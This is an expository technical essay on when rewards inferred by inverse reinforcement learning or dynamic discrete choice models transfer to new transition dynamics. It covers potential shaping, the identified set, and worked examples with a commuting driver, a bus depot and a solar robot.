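# Reward transfer to new dynamics as a problem of counterfactual identification

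## What does it mean for a learned reward to transfer?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that whoever produced the behaviour was pursuing some goal competently. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a known reward, such as 1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss, and searches for behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell introduced IRL to machine learning in 2000. Econometricians had already been doing much the same for over a decade under the name dynamic discrete choice (DDC), in which an agent chooses from a finite set of options and each choice affects the situations it faces later. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together.

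People in both fields often want to use the reward in a different environment from the one where they observed the behaviour. An engineer may want a robot to pursue the demonstrated goal in a different building, and an economist may want to know how firms will invest once demand becomes more volatile. They hope the reward will carry over, or transfer, when actions have different consequences. Whether it does depends on how much the observed behaviour revealed about the reward and on what they want to know in the new environment.

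### The model, and what a copy of behaviour leaves out

Both fields work with the Markov decision process. Take a driver on the way to work. From home a single road leads to a junction, where the driver takes either the bridge or the valley road. The bridge comes out on a riverside street and the valley road on a hillside street, and either street leads to work, where the trip ends. The driver's position is the state s, and the road taken is the action a. The reward r(s,a) measures how much the driver likes or dislikes each stretch, all things considered: time, hills, traffic, scenery. The transition law P(s'|s,a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state, which here just means where each road comes out. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next step's value relative to the present one. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action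 in each state. (Economists ordinarily use "policy" for a government measure such as a tax, a standing source of confusion between the fields.)

The value V(s) of a state is the discounted total reward that the agent collects from there by choosing optimally. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') ].

Google has used IRL to model travellers' route preferences. Rawat and Rust report that the model had 360 million parameters and drew on 110 million trips, and that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They know of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

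A simpler way to reproduce the driver's behaviour is to record how often the driver takes each road and choose roads at the same rates. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning or behaviour cloning. Its counterpart in econometrics is the reduced-form model, which summarises behaviour without making claims about preferences. Copying doesn't require the assumption that the driver chooses well, but the recorded frequencies depend on the road map as well as the driver's preferences. The driver may avoid the bridge because they dislike the bridge itself or the street it leads to, and the frequencies don't distinguish between these reasons. If roadworks divert the bridge traffic onto the hillside street, the copy will continue to avoid the bridge at the old rate, whether or not the driver would.

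The reward is defined on individual stretches of road, and the map is used only in solving the Bellman equation. So one can keep r, replace the training dynamics P with the target dynamics P', and solve again. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between a cloned policy and a reward in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but add that the reward transfers only "in principle". Transfer also requires the driver's tastes to stay the same when the roads change. As an example of how badly a copied policy can fail, Rawat and Rust cite an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot, trained by an imitation method, failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs.

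Copying does better when past data contain the right variation. If a tax has changed often enough, a reduced-form model can include the tax rate as a variable and predict from past responses. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been one of the highest in the world and has changed little, so Gillingham and colleagues had no such record to use. Instead, they estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and simulated the car market under lower ones.

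### One probabilistic model under two names

An agent who solves the Bellman equation always takes the best action, so its choice in a given state can vary only when actions tie. Real drivers at the same junction make different choices on different mornings. The model therefore gives probability zero to some choices that drivers made, which makes it useless for statistics. The two fields fixed this problem in different ways and arrived at the same formulas.

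Econometricians add to the reward of each action a shock ε(a), which the agent sees and the observer does not. This morning there is a favourite programme on the radio and the longer road is welcome. The agent still takes the best action, shock included, but to the observer the choice looks random. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a now and choosing optimally afterwards, leaving out today's shock. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale, then the probability that action a comes out on top is

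π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b),

and the expected value of the best option is log Σ_b exp Q(s,b). Economists call the formula for π the multinomial logit; in machine learning it is the softmax.

In entropy-regularised IRL there are no shocks. The agent instead receives a bonus for randomising, equal to the entropy H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero for a certain choice and largest for an even spread. In each state the agent picks the probabilities q(a) that maximise Σ q(a)Q(s,a) + H(q). Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier η to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives Q(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0. Hence q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is the softmax again, and substituting it back gives log Σ_b exp Q(s,b) for the maximum. With the same choice rule and the same value for being in a state, the two models share one recursion:

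Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) log Σ_b exp Q(s',b).

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence for mean-zero shocks of unit scale and an entropy weight of 1. Applying the right-hand side of the recursion to any two candidate Q functions multiplies the distance between them by at most γ, so there is exactly one solution. The same r, γ and P therefore yield the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories in both models. Shocks with a non-zero mean would shift every Q by the same constant without changing the policy. For shocks of scale σ, the matching entropy weight is σ. As σ approaches zero, the agent's choice approaches the deterministic choice given by the plain Bellman equation.

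The entropy bonus in the IRL model equals the average shock that the agent receives in the DDC model. An action that the agent rarely takes needs a large shock to be chosen, and the average shock of action a when the agent picks it is −log π(a|s). Averaging this over the agent's choices gives the entropy. Nobody can use records of states, actions and next states to tell the two models apart, though Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. The equivalence does not cover all of IRL. An early Bayesian version puts the ordinary Q of the plain Bellman equation into the softmax, which treats the randomness as error.

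| Notation | Dynamic discrete choice | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| r(s,a) | payoff, flow utility (often π or u) | reward |
| P, with one matrix P_a per action | state transition process (often F_a) | dynamics, transition kernel |
| γ | discount factor (often β) | discount factor |
| π(a\|s) | conditional choice probabilities | soft optimal policy |
| Q(s,a) | conditional or choice-specific value | soft Q-function |
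| source of randomness | preference shocks unseen by the observer | entropy bonus |
| use under P' | counterfactual | transfer |

Inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice modeling share a purpose as well as a formula. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes both as ways to infer hidden rewards and then evaluate counterfactuals, meaning outcomes in an environment that differs from the observed one.

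### Two drivers whom nobody can tell apart

Suppose the observer has watched enough mornings to ignore sampling error, and the driver takes the bridge on 29 per cent of them. By the softmax formula, the whole bridge route is then worth about 0.9 less than the valley route, in units of the shock scale, because log(0.29/0.71) ≈ −0.9. Let γ be 0.9, and let the valley road and the hillside street carry a reward of zero. A bridge-averse reward, with −0.9 for crossing the bridge and 0 for the riverside street, produces the observed 29 per cent. So does a riverside-averse reward, with 0 for the bridge and −1 for the riverside street, which is discounted to −0.9 at the junction because it lies one step ahead.

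These rewards are observationally equivalent, meaning that they imply the same observable behaviour under the training dynamics. More generally, Heckman (2021), a set of lecture slides on the econometrics of identification, defines two parameter values as observationally equivalent if the same set of knowable facts is compatible with both. The identified set contains every reward that produces exactly the observed choice probabilities, given the training dynamics and the maintained assumptions about γ and the shocks. It contains many more rewards than these two, because choices do not change under potential shaping, which adds any function of the current state to the reward and subtracts γ times that function's expected value at the next state.

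Point identification means that no two distinct candidates are observationally equivalent. For rewards, the useful version is point identification up to a constant, where the rewards in the identified set differ only by a constant added to every state and action. Adding a constant c raises the value of every state by c/(1−γ) under any transition law, so it never changes which action is chosen.

If bridge traffic is diverted to the hillside street, the bridge-averse driver still crosses on 29 per cent of mornings, but the riverside-averse driver no longer has a reason to avoid the bridge and crosses on 50 per cent. The observer could not have predicted which would happen from any amount of data collected on the old road map. If the town instead charges bridge users a toll that the driver feels as 0.5, the bridge route is worth 1.4 less than the valley route under either reward, and both drivers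 cross on 20 per cent of mornings. The response to the toll is an identified counterfactual because it is the same for every reward in the identified set. The observer can therefore predict it without knowing which reward is true.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) builds on this distinction between identifying the model and identifying the answer. It reports that earlier work in economics had covered both cases, showing that behaviour is predictable when payoffs change by amounts fixed in advance but, in general, not when the transition process changes. A learned reward therefore can't in general be relied on to predict behaviour under new dynamics, though there may be exceptions.

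The idea that answering a question may not require the whole model is older than either field. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, credits it to Jacob Marschak, who wrote in 1953, during the first wave of structural econometrics, which aimed to estimate every parameter of an economic model and then forecast the effect of any policy. Marschak observed that many policy questions require only certain combinations of the parameters, which are often much easier to identify than the individual parameters. Heckman named the resulting advice Marschak's Maxim: solve well-posed economic problems with minimal assumptions. He offered it as a middle way between full structural models, whose estimates had proved fragile, and a purely experimental approach that he thought had abandoned economic theory.

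The driver example shows both the appeal of the maxim and its limitation. For the toll, the observer needs only one combination, the reward of the bridge plus γ times the reward of the riverside street, which the data identify as −0.9. But Heckman requires the combination to be policy-invariant, so the intervention must leave it unchanged. The toll does leave it unchanged, but the diversion changes it because the combination depends on the road map. After the roadworks, the relevant sum is the reward of the bridge plus γ times that of the *hillside* street. Any change of dynamics can alter the relevant combination in this way.

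### Prediction, advice and welfare

"Transfer" can refer to at least three goals. The first is to predict the agent's choices in the new environment, as a traffic planner does. The second is to find a policy that serves the agent well there, as the maker of a navigation app does. The third is to determine how much better or worse off the change leaves the agent, as a town council should before it closes a road. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) lists forecasting an intervention's effects in other environments, including its effects on well-being, as a separate policy problem.

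For the navigation app, the natural measure is regret, which is the value the agent loses under the true reward by following the app's policy instead of the best one in the same environment. Villin and colleagues score a learned reward by its worst regret over a set of possible dynamics. Transfer is exact when the regret is zero, meaning that the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is also optimal for the true one.

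A wrong prediction can still be harmless as advice. If the driver is riverside-averse but the observer has settled on the bridge-averse reward, the prediction is off by 21 percentage points once the diversion is in place. But both routes are then equally good apart from the daily shocks, so the driver loses no reward by following the app down the valley road. Under the scoring of Villin and colleagues, which counts the entropy bonus, a driver who follows the learned softmax policy loses about 0.09. The loss in plain reward is larger for the opposite mistake. A bridge-averse driver whom the app sends over the bridge every second morning loses 0.45 per trip on average, whereas one who always takes the valley road loses nothing.

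Small errors in the reward also cause little regret. In the analysis by Villin and colleagues, regret grows roughly with the square of the error, weighted by how sensitive the optimal policy under the new dynamics is to that error. Halving the error in the driver's reward therefore cuts the loss from 0.09 to about 0.02. But if the randomness really comes from shocks that only the driver sees, an app that copies the driver's frequencies will pick the bridge on the wrong mornings. The entropy bonus will then count gains that the driver never receives.

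Predicting a change in welfare requires more information than predicting choices. Suppose the council closes the junction and sends all traffic from home onto the riverside street. Drivers then have no choice to make, so the prediction is trivially right and the regret is zero under every reward. But the riverside-averse driver loses 0.9 more from the closure than the bridge-averse driver, and we can't tell from the old choices which of them is affected. Choices depend on differences between the actions available in one state, while a change in value also depends on how good one state is compared with another. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, in general, identifying behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying welfare.

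If every reward in the identified set implies the same choices under P', then the true reward implies them too, so those choices can be predicted and an engineer can get exact transfer from any reward in the set. But advice can be harmless even when choices cannot be predicted, as the diversion example showed. Rawat and Rust note that econometricians care most about evaluating counterfactual policies, and IRL researchers about training agents from demonstrations. An econometrician's proof that some behaviour cannot be predicted therefore does not rule out a good policy for the engineer unless it is joined to a further argument about regret.

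## What does behaviour in one environment reveal about the reward?

The driver's choices at the junction revealed only a combined reward for the bridge and the street beyond it. Similarly, choices in any Markov decision process show how actions compare when their consequences are included, and the observer has to infer the reward of each step from those comparisons. A few lines of algebra give every reward that fits the choices.

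The observer assumes a value for γ and a distribution for the shocks, here the unit-scale Gumbel, and estimates the policy π and the transition probabilities P by counting. The share of visits to state s on which the agent took action a estimates π(a|s), and the share of those occasions that led to s' estimates P(s'|s,a). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that both estimates converge to the truth if the agent can get from any state to any other, because a softmax agent eventually tries every action. From here on, we assume the observer knows π and P exactly.

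### From choice probabilities to rewards

Let V(s) now stand for the value of being in state s before the day's shocks arrive, which is log Σ_b exp Q(s,b). The softmax formula then becomes π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), or in logs

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s).

V(s) cancels when we compare two actions in the same state, so Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s). Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. It also works with other known shock distributions, but a different function replaces the log. Comparing actions within a state cannot reveal V(s), because adding the same number to every Q in that state doesn't change the softmax.

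By definition, Q(s,a) is also the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s').

It helps to stack the states. Let r_a, p_a and V be columns with one entry per state, holding the rewards of action a, its choice probabilities and the values, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

r_a = log p_a + (I − γP_a)V.

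Every reward that produces the observed choices satisfies this equation with its own V. The converse also holds. If we choose any numbers for V and compute r from the equation, an agent with that reward will behave exactly as observed. To see why, let Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). Since the probabilities in a state sum to one, log Σ_b exp Q(s,b) is V(s). The right-hand side of the recursion is then r(s,a) plus γ times the expected next V, which equals Q(s,a) because of how we computed r. So this Q solves the recursion, which has only one solution, and its softmax is π. Cao and colleagues prove the same theorem by showing that the agent's actual value can be neither above nor below the chosen V in any state.

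The identified set is therefore every reward function the formula produces as V ranges over all functions of the state. With S states and A actions, there are S·A unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so they supply only S·(A−1) independent numbers. The remaining S degrees of freedom are the values V(s). One is harmless, because adding a constant c to V in every state only adds (1−γ)c to every reward. The other S−1 reflect real uncertainty about what the agent wants, which more data of the same kind will not reduce.

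Economists found this result first. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit it to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the full statement, that two rewards yield the same choices under the same P and γ exactly when they differ by a term of the form (I − γP_a)V. Cao and colleagues proved this statement for entropy-regularised agents in 2021.

### Taking one action as the reference

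Economists usually write the set without V. Most of the driver's states offer only one road, so a better example here is the manager of a bus depot who decides each month whether to keep or replace an engine. This is a simplified version of a problem that Rust studied in 1987. The engine is new or old, and next month it will be old if the manager keeps it and new if the manager replaces it. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the manager replaces 10 per cent of new engines and 50 per cent of old ones.

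Choose a reference action J and solve its equation for V:

V = (I − γP_J)^(-1) (r_J − log p_J).

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_J + γ²P_J² + …, which adds up the discounted future visits to each state by an agent who takes J for ever. Putting this V into the equation for any other action gives

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)^(-1) and b_a = log p_a − A_a log p_J.

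The matrix A_a depends only on the dynamics and the discount factor. The choices enter only through b_a. If all actions lead to the same future, then P_a = P_J and A_a is the identity, so r_a − r_J = log p_a − log p_J. This is the ordinary logit model of a one-off choice, which reveals reward differences within a state exactly. In a dynamic problem A_a mixes the states together. With keeping as the reference, the depot has

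r(new, replace) = 0.1 r(new, keep) + 0.9 r(old, keep) − 1.67

r(old, replace) = −0.9 r(new, keep) + 1.9 r(old, keep) + 0.53.

If keeping an old engine were worth 1 more per month than the observer had thought, the reward for replacing it would have to be 1.9 higher to leave the manager's choices unchanged. A manager who always kept the engine would gain 10 in discounted value starting from an old engine, and 9 starting from a new one, since the gain would begin a month later. Replacing an old engine must also gain 10. The new engine next month contributes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 of this, and the reward for replacing has to supply the remaining 1.9.

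Four rewards and two independent choice probabilities leave two free numbers. Three members of the identified set, each implying the same 10 and 50 per cent, look like this:

| Member of the set | Keep new | Keep old | Replace new | Replace old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping is worth zero | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | 0.53 |
| Old engines cost more to run | 0 | −2.20 | −3.65 | −3.65 |
| Log of the choice probabilities | −0.11 | −0.69 | −2.30 | −0.69 |

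Most people would describe a depot as the second row does. In the first row, the manager doesn't mind running old engines and enjoys replacing them.

The third row shows the reward with V = 0, which exists for every problem. An agent with this reward values every state equally and so has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues observe that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, often makes π(a|s) proportional to exp r(s,a), which treats the demonstrator as myopic in this way. Such a reward has no advantage over a copied policy, because V = 0 solves the recursion under any dynamics, and solving it again in a new environment returns the old choice probabilities.

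### Potential shaping

Any two members of the identified set differ by (I − γP_a)V, where V is the difference between their value functions, because the term log p_a cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This difference is a case of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 when they asked which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing the optimal behaviour.

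The bonuses don't affect the agent's decisions because they add up to the same total whatever it does. An agent that passes through states s0, s1, s2 and so on collects V(s0) − γV(s1), then γ(V(s1) − γV(s2)), and so on. The later terms cancel, leaving only V(s0). The rewards of the two drivers in the road example differ by bonuses of this kind. If V is −1 on the riverside street and 0 everywhere else, shaping adds 0.9 to the bridge and subtracts 1 from the riverside street, which turns the bridge-averse reward into the riverside-averse one.

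In matrix form, let E copy a function of the state to every action and let P stack the matrices P_a. The shaping space is the image of E − γP. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the identified set as the true reward plus this space, which has S dimensions and contains the constants. They also explain geometrically why shaping doesn't change behaviour. Each policy has a vector of the discounted shares of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair, and the policy's expected reward is proportional to the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares. The shaping space is perpendicular to the difference between any two such vectors, so a shaping term changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. These results hold for any bonus, not only entropy, that makes the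 agent give every action a positive probability.

The 1999 theorem covers every transition law, but it doesn't guarantee that the shaping in a learned r(s,a) stays harmless under new dynamics. The theorem's bonus depends on the state that actually comes next, whereas the shaping term in r(s,a) is an average over next states that the observer computed with the training dynamics. Under P' the correct average is different, and a fixed table of rewards doesn't adjust to it.

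### Why fixing one action's reward adds no evidence

An analyst who wants to report a single reward has to pick one from the set. The usual choice in economics is to set r_J = 0 for some reference action J, after which r_a = b_a. Kang shows how to carry this out without ever solving for an optimal policy. With the reference reward at zero, V satisfies

V(s) = −log π(J|s) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,J) V(s'),

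a linear equation with one solution. From V the analyst gets Q, and from Q the reward. The reference action may even differ from state to state.

Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. This is right about the fit, since the model can still reproduce any choice probabilities that are all positive, and so no record of choices could count against the assumption. But r_J = 0 amounts to S separate assumptions about the agent, one for each state, and only the overall level of the reward can be set freely. The normalisation is harmless in a one-off choice, where only differences within a state matter. In the depot, setting the reward of keeping an engine to zero means assuming that an old engine is no more trouble to run than a new one, and the odd pleasure in replacing old engines follows from that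 assumption.

Setting the reward of replacement to zero instead gives the second row of the table with 3.65 added to every entry. This is the better choice if replacing an engine costs the same whatever its condition. It is wrong if the depot can sell the old engine for more when it is in good condition. Which of these is true depends on the market for used engines, and we can't learn about that market from the manager's choices.

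Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe the same difficulty in models of firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers have to restrict the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entry or the scrap value of a closed firm, and they usually set one of them to zero, although data on entry costs and scrap values are very rare. If the researcher sets a positive fixed cost to zero, operating looks more profitable than it is, and the estimated entry costs and scrap values must rise to explain the observed choices. If the researcher sets the scrap value to zero, entering looks less attractive, and the estimated entry cost has to fall, sometimes below zero. Other kinds of restriction have the same problem, because any S independent restrictions that single out one reward are equivalent to stipulating r_J, perhaps at nonzero values.

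Evidence about V has to come from outside the observed choices, because no number of them can supply it. In a study of American farmland, Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices as a measure of V, since the price of a field should reflect what its owner can expect to earn from it. This let them test an earlier model by Paul Scott, who had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero for lack of guidance, and they rejected his restrictions. Their test depends on assumptions about how land markets work.

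### When the expert is perfectly optimal

Suppose the depot manager always keeps a new engine and always replaces an old one. The logs of the choice probabilities are then zero or minus infinity, so the derivation fails. The observer learns only that the chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives.

Collect the rewards of the chosen actions in a column r_* and their transition probabilities in a matrix P_*, with one row per state. There are no shocks now, so V is simply (I − γP_*)^(-1) r_*. No alternative may beat it, so r_a + γP_a V ≤ V in every state. Rearranged, this is

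r_a ≤ (I − γP_a)(I − γP_*)^(-1) r_*.

The matrix on the right is again A_a, with the expert's own choices as the reference, but b_a no longer appears and the condition is now an inequality instead of an equation. If the reward depends only on the state, the condition simplifies to (P_* − P_a)(I − γP_*)^(-1) r ≥ 0. Ng and Russell (2000) treated this case.

The observer learns much less from the perfectly consistent manager than from the one whose choices vary. Suppose the observer knows that new engines cost nothing to run, that old ones cost c a month, and that any replacement costs R. The manager who replaces 10 per cent of new engines and 50 per cent of old ones must then have c = 2.20 and R = 3.65. From the perfectly consistent manager, the observer learns only that R is not negative and that c is at least R/1.9, or about 53 per cent of R. The observer also can't determine the scale of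 c and R, because there are no shocks to serve as a unit.

Some of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour are absurd. A constant reward makes every action optimal, including the observed ones. A reward that takes the same positive value for the observed action in every state, and zero for any other action, also fits. Cao and colleagues let this positive value vary freely from state to state, which is too permissive because a large enough value in one state would draw the agent away from the observed actions in others to reach it.

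Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise all the rewards that fit the behaviour when the observer sees every optimal action. A reward fits if, for some value function, the expected reward of each optimal action equals the value of the current state minus the discounted expected value of the next state, and the expected reward of every other action is less than that difference. The set therefore includes the true reward with any potential shaping, plus an arbitrary penalty for each action the expert avoids. If the expert shows only one of several equally good actions, a reward that fits the demonstrations may have different optimal policies from the true reward even under the training dynamics.

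A softmax agent's behaviour reveals much more about the reward than optimal behaviour does. Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax agent's choice probabilities determine how the true reward ranks all policies under the training dynamics. They find the same for the early Bayesian model that puts the ordinary Q into the softmax. Optimal behaviour determines this ranking only in problems with one state and two actions. The softmax agent sometimes takes the worse action, and how often it does so shows how much worse that action is. But the observer must assume a distribution for the shocks to convert the frequency into an amount, so the extra precision is only as reliable as that assumption.

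### When the reward depends on the next state

In many machine learning papers, the reward r(s,a,s') depends on the next state s'. The agent chooses an action before it knows the next state, so only the expected reward Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s') affects its decision. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call any change to the reward that preserves this expectation S'-redistribution. Such a change can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another to compensate, and it can set the reward for an impossible next state to any value.

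Suppose the driver's bridge is a drawbridge that opens for boats one morning in ten, making the driver late to the riverside street. An average reward of −0.9 for the crossing fits a driver who dislikes the bridge equally every morning. It also fits one who minds only the delay, at −9, and one who dislikes every crossing at −1 but, on mornings when the bridge opens, enjoys watching the boats enough to cancel this out. All three make the same choices until the bridge opens more or less often.

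This ambiguity adds to the one from potential shaping. In the depot, each of the eight combinations of state, action and next state has its own reward, but there are still only two independent choice probabilities, so the number of free reward values rises from two to six. Four of the eight combinations never occur, such as keeping an engine and finding it new next month, so their rewards can be anything.

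Cao and colleagues hold that writing the reward as r(s,a,s') adds nothing in a fixed environment, since its average over s' can always replace it. They are right when the aim is to explain behaviour under the training dynamics. Skalse and Abate object that the average hides important structure, which matters once the reward has to work under other dynamics, where the same r(s,a,s') has a different average. Outside evidence like that used in the farmland study would not help here, because V also depends only on the average. To separate the two explanations of the driver's dislike, the observer would need to know how the driver feels about being late.

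## Under which new dynamics is behaviour determined without knowing the reward?

Observed choices do not determine the values V, so the reward an analyst reports usually differs from the true one by an unknown shaping term. This term does not change behaviour under the training dynamics P. Whether it changes behaviour under the target dynamics P' depends only on how the two transition laws are related, so an analyst who knows both laws can check without learning anything more about the agent.

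For action a, the shaping term is (I − γP_a)V. It splits into two parts:

(I − γP_a)V = (I − γP'_a)V + γ(P'_a − P_a)V.

The part with I − γP'_a is a shaping term under the new law P', so it does not change behaviour there. The leftover, γ(P'_a − P_a)V, acts as a bonus or penalty wherever an action now leads to states with a different average V. When the roadworks sent bridge traffic to the hillside street, the leftover was a bonus of 0.9 for taking the bridge, so the riverside-averse driver crossed more often than the bridge-averse one. The analyst can predict behaviour under P' only if the leftover is also a shaping term under P' for every V.

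### The criterion and its proof

Take one action J as the reference again. Every reward in the identified set satisfies

r_a − A_a r_J = log p_a − A_a log p_J, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)^(-1).

The analyst knows the right-hand side, so the choices identify the combination r_a − A_a r_J for each action. Multiplied by (I − γP_a)^(-1), it becomes the value of taking a for ever minus the value of taking J for ever, apart from the shocks. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, point out that choices identify this difference. But to predict choices under P', the analyst needs r_a − A'_a r_J, where A'_a is the same matrix computed from P'. This leads to the following criterion:

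*All rewards in the identified set imply the same choices under P' if and only if A_a = A'_a for every action a.*

Kalouptsidi and colleagues state the condition in this form, as a special case of a theorem that also covers changes to the reward. They credit the underlying result to Norets and Tang and to Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's 2013 working paper *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, which appeared in a journal the following year. The general theorem needs calculus because rewards may change nonlinearly, but subtraction is enough when only the dynamics change.

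Suppose that A_a = A'_a for every action, and take any reward r in the identified set. The equation above then holds with A'_a in place of A_a. If we set V' = (I − γP'_J)^(-1)(r_J − log p_J), it becomes

r_a = log p_a + (I − γP'_a)V'.

This is the formula for a reward that produces the choice probabilities p, now under P'. Every reward in the set therefore produces p under P'.

For the converse, suppose that A_a and A'_a differ for some action a. Then A_a w and A'_a w differ for some column vector w. Take any reward in the set. Adding w to the reward of J and A_b w to the reward of each other action b gives another reward in the set, because r_b − A_b r_J does not change. If the old and new rewards implied the same choices p' under P', then log p'_a − A'_a log p'_J would be the same for both, and so would r_a − A'_a r_J. But the addition changes r_a − A'_a r_J by A_a w − A'_a w, which is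 not zero, so the two rewards imply different choices under P'.

The criterion holds exactly when P and P' have the same shaping space. Let w = (I − γP_J)V be the shaping term of the reference action J. The shaping term of any other action a is then A_a w. The shaping space under P therefore consists of all reward functions that assign w to J and A_a w to every other action a, for some w. Under P', A'_a replaces A_a. Since the entry for J fixes w, the two spaces coincide only if A_a w = A'_a w for every w and a. The shaping space doesn't depend on which action serves as the reference, so the criterion doesn't either.

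The proof also shows that when the criterion holds, the agent makes the same choices under P' as under P. The condition A_a = A'_a doesn't involve the agent's choices, so a change of dynamics that satisfies it leaves behaviour unchanged whatever the agent's reward. A copied policy then predicts as well as a learned reward, which weakens the usual case for learning the reward. If the analyst knows nothing about the reward beyond the observed choices, and only the dynamics change, then either the copied policy is already right or the choices don't determine what the agent will do under P'.

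The same is true of agents that always take the best action. Any reward is a shaping term minus each action's shortfall, which is how much worse the action is than the best one in its state. If P and P' have the same shaping space, the shortfalls are the same under both, so the best actions are too.

### A robot in two rooms

A solar-powered robot moves between two rooms. The sunlight reward is 1 per step in room 2, which is sunny, and 0 in room 1, whatever the robot does. The robot has two commands. In training, "stay" keeps it where it is, and "switch" moves it to the other room with probability 0.5. The discount factor is 0.5.

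Shaping with V = 0 in room 1 and V = −2 in room 2 produces an equivalent reward, which we call the switching reward. It is 0 for "stay" in either room, +0.5 for "switch" in room 1 and −0.5 for "switch" in room 2. A robot with this reward is rewarded for trying to leave room 1 and penalised for trying to leave room 2, but the sun itself has no effect on its reward. With unit-scale shocks, both robots choose "switch" 58 per cent of the time in room 1 and 42 per cent of the time in room 2.

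Now let x_stay and x_switch be the probabilities that the two commands move the robot, the same from either room. The matrix I − γP_a multiplies any function that is v in room 1 and −v in room 2 by 1 − γ(1 − 2x_a), which is (1 + 2x_a)/2 when γ = 0.5. So A_switch multiplies such a function by

(1 + 2x_switch) / (1 + 2x_stay).

A_switch leaves constants as they are, so with two rooms this ratio determines the whole matrix. In training it is 2.

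| Probability of moving under "stay" and "switch" | Ratio | Sunlight reward: "switch" in room 1 | Switching reward: "switch" in room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 (training) | 2 | 58% | 58% |
| 0.25 and 1 | 2 | 58% | 58% |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 42% | 66% |

Suppose the robot's wheels start to slip and it also gets a stronger motor, so that "stay" moves it a quarter of the time and "switch" always does. The ratio is still 2, so both rewards imply the old behaviour. For the robot that likes the sun, "switch" now gets it into room 2 more reliably, but room 2 is worth less because the robot soon slips out of it. These effects cancel exactly, so the better command beats the worse one by 1/3 in each room, as in training.

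Suppose instead that a wiring fault makes "stay" move the robot to the other room half the time and "switch" never move it. The ratio falls to 0.5 and the predictions differ. If an engineer has learned the switching reward and trains a robot to take the best action under it, the robot commands "switch" in room 1 and remains there, collecting 0.5 under the learned reward each time. In room 2 it commands "stay" until it moves back to room 1. If the true goal was sunlight, the robot earns 0 from a start in room 1, where the best policy would earn 2/3, and 4/3 from a start in room 2, where the best policy would earn 2, so it loses 2/3 from either start.

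New dynamics that leave behaviour unchanged can still make the agent better or worse off, and the analyst can't tell which from the agent's choices. With the slipping wheels and the stronger motor, a robot that starts in room 1 and always takes the better command gains 2/9 under the sunlight reward and loses 1/9 under the switching reward. To predict the change in value, Kalouptsidi and colleagues add a second condition, which requires the reference action to keep its old transition matrix when only the dynamics change. Together with A_a = A'_a, this forces every other action to keep its old matrix too. So without outside evidence about the reward, the analyst can't work out the welfare effect of any real change in the dynamics.

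### How rare such changes are

Each row of a transition matrix holds S probabilities that sum to one, so a matrix has S(S−1) free entries and a transition law with A actions has S(S−1)A. The criterion requires

I − γP'_a = A_a (I − γP'_J)

for every action. The analyst may therefore choose P'_J, but this choice fixes the matrices of all other actions. Their rows automatically sum to one, because A_a maps the constant function 1 to itself. They might still contain negative entries. If every probability in the training law is positive, however, a P'_J close enough to P_J gives matrices close to the old P_a, whose entries are then still positive. The qualifying targets thus form a family of dimension S(S−1) among the S(S−1)A dimensions of all transition laws. With ten states and four actions, that is 90 out of 360. A target drawn at random from a continuous distribution falls in this family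 with probability zero, much as a random point in a square almost never lands on a given line.

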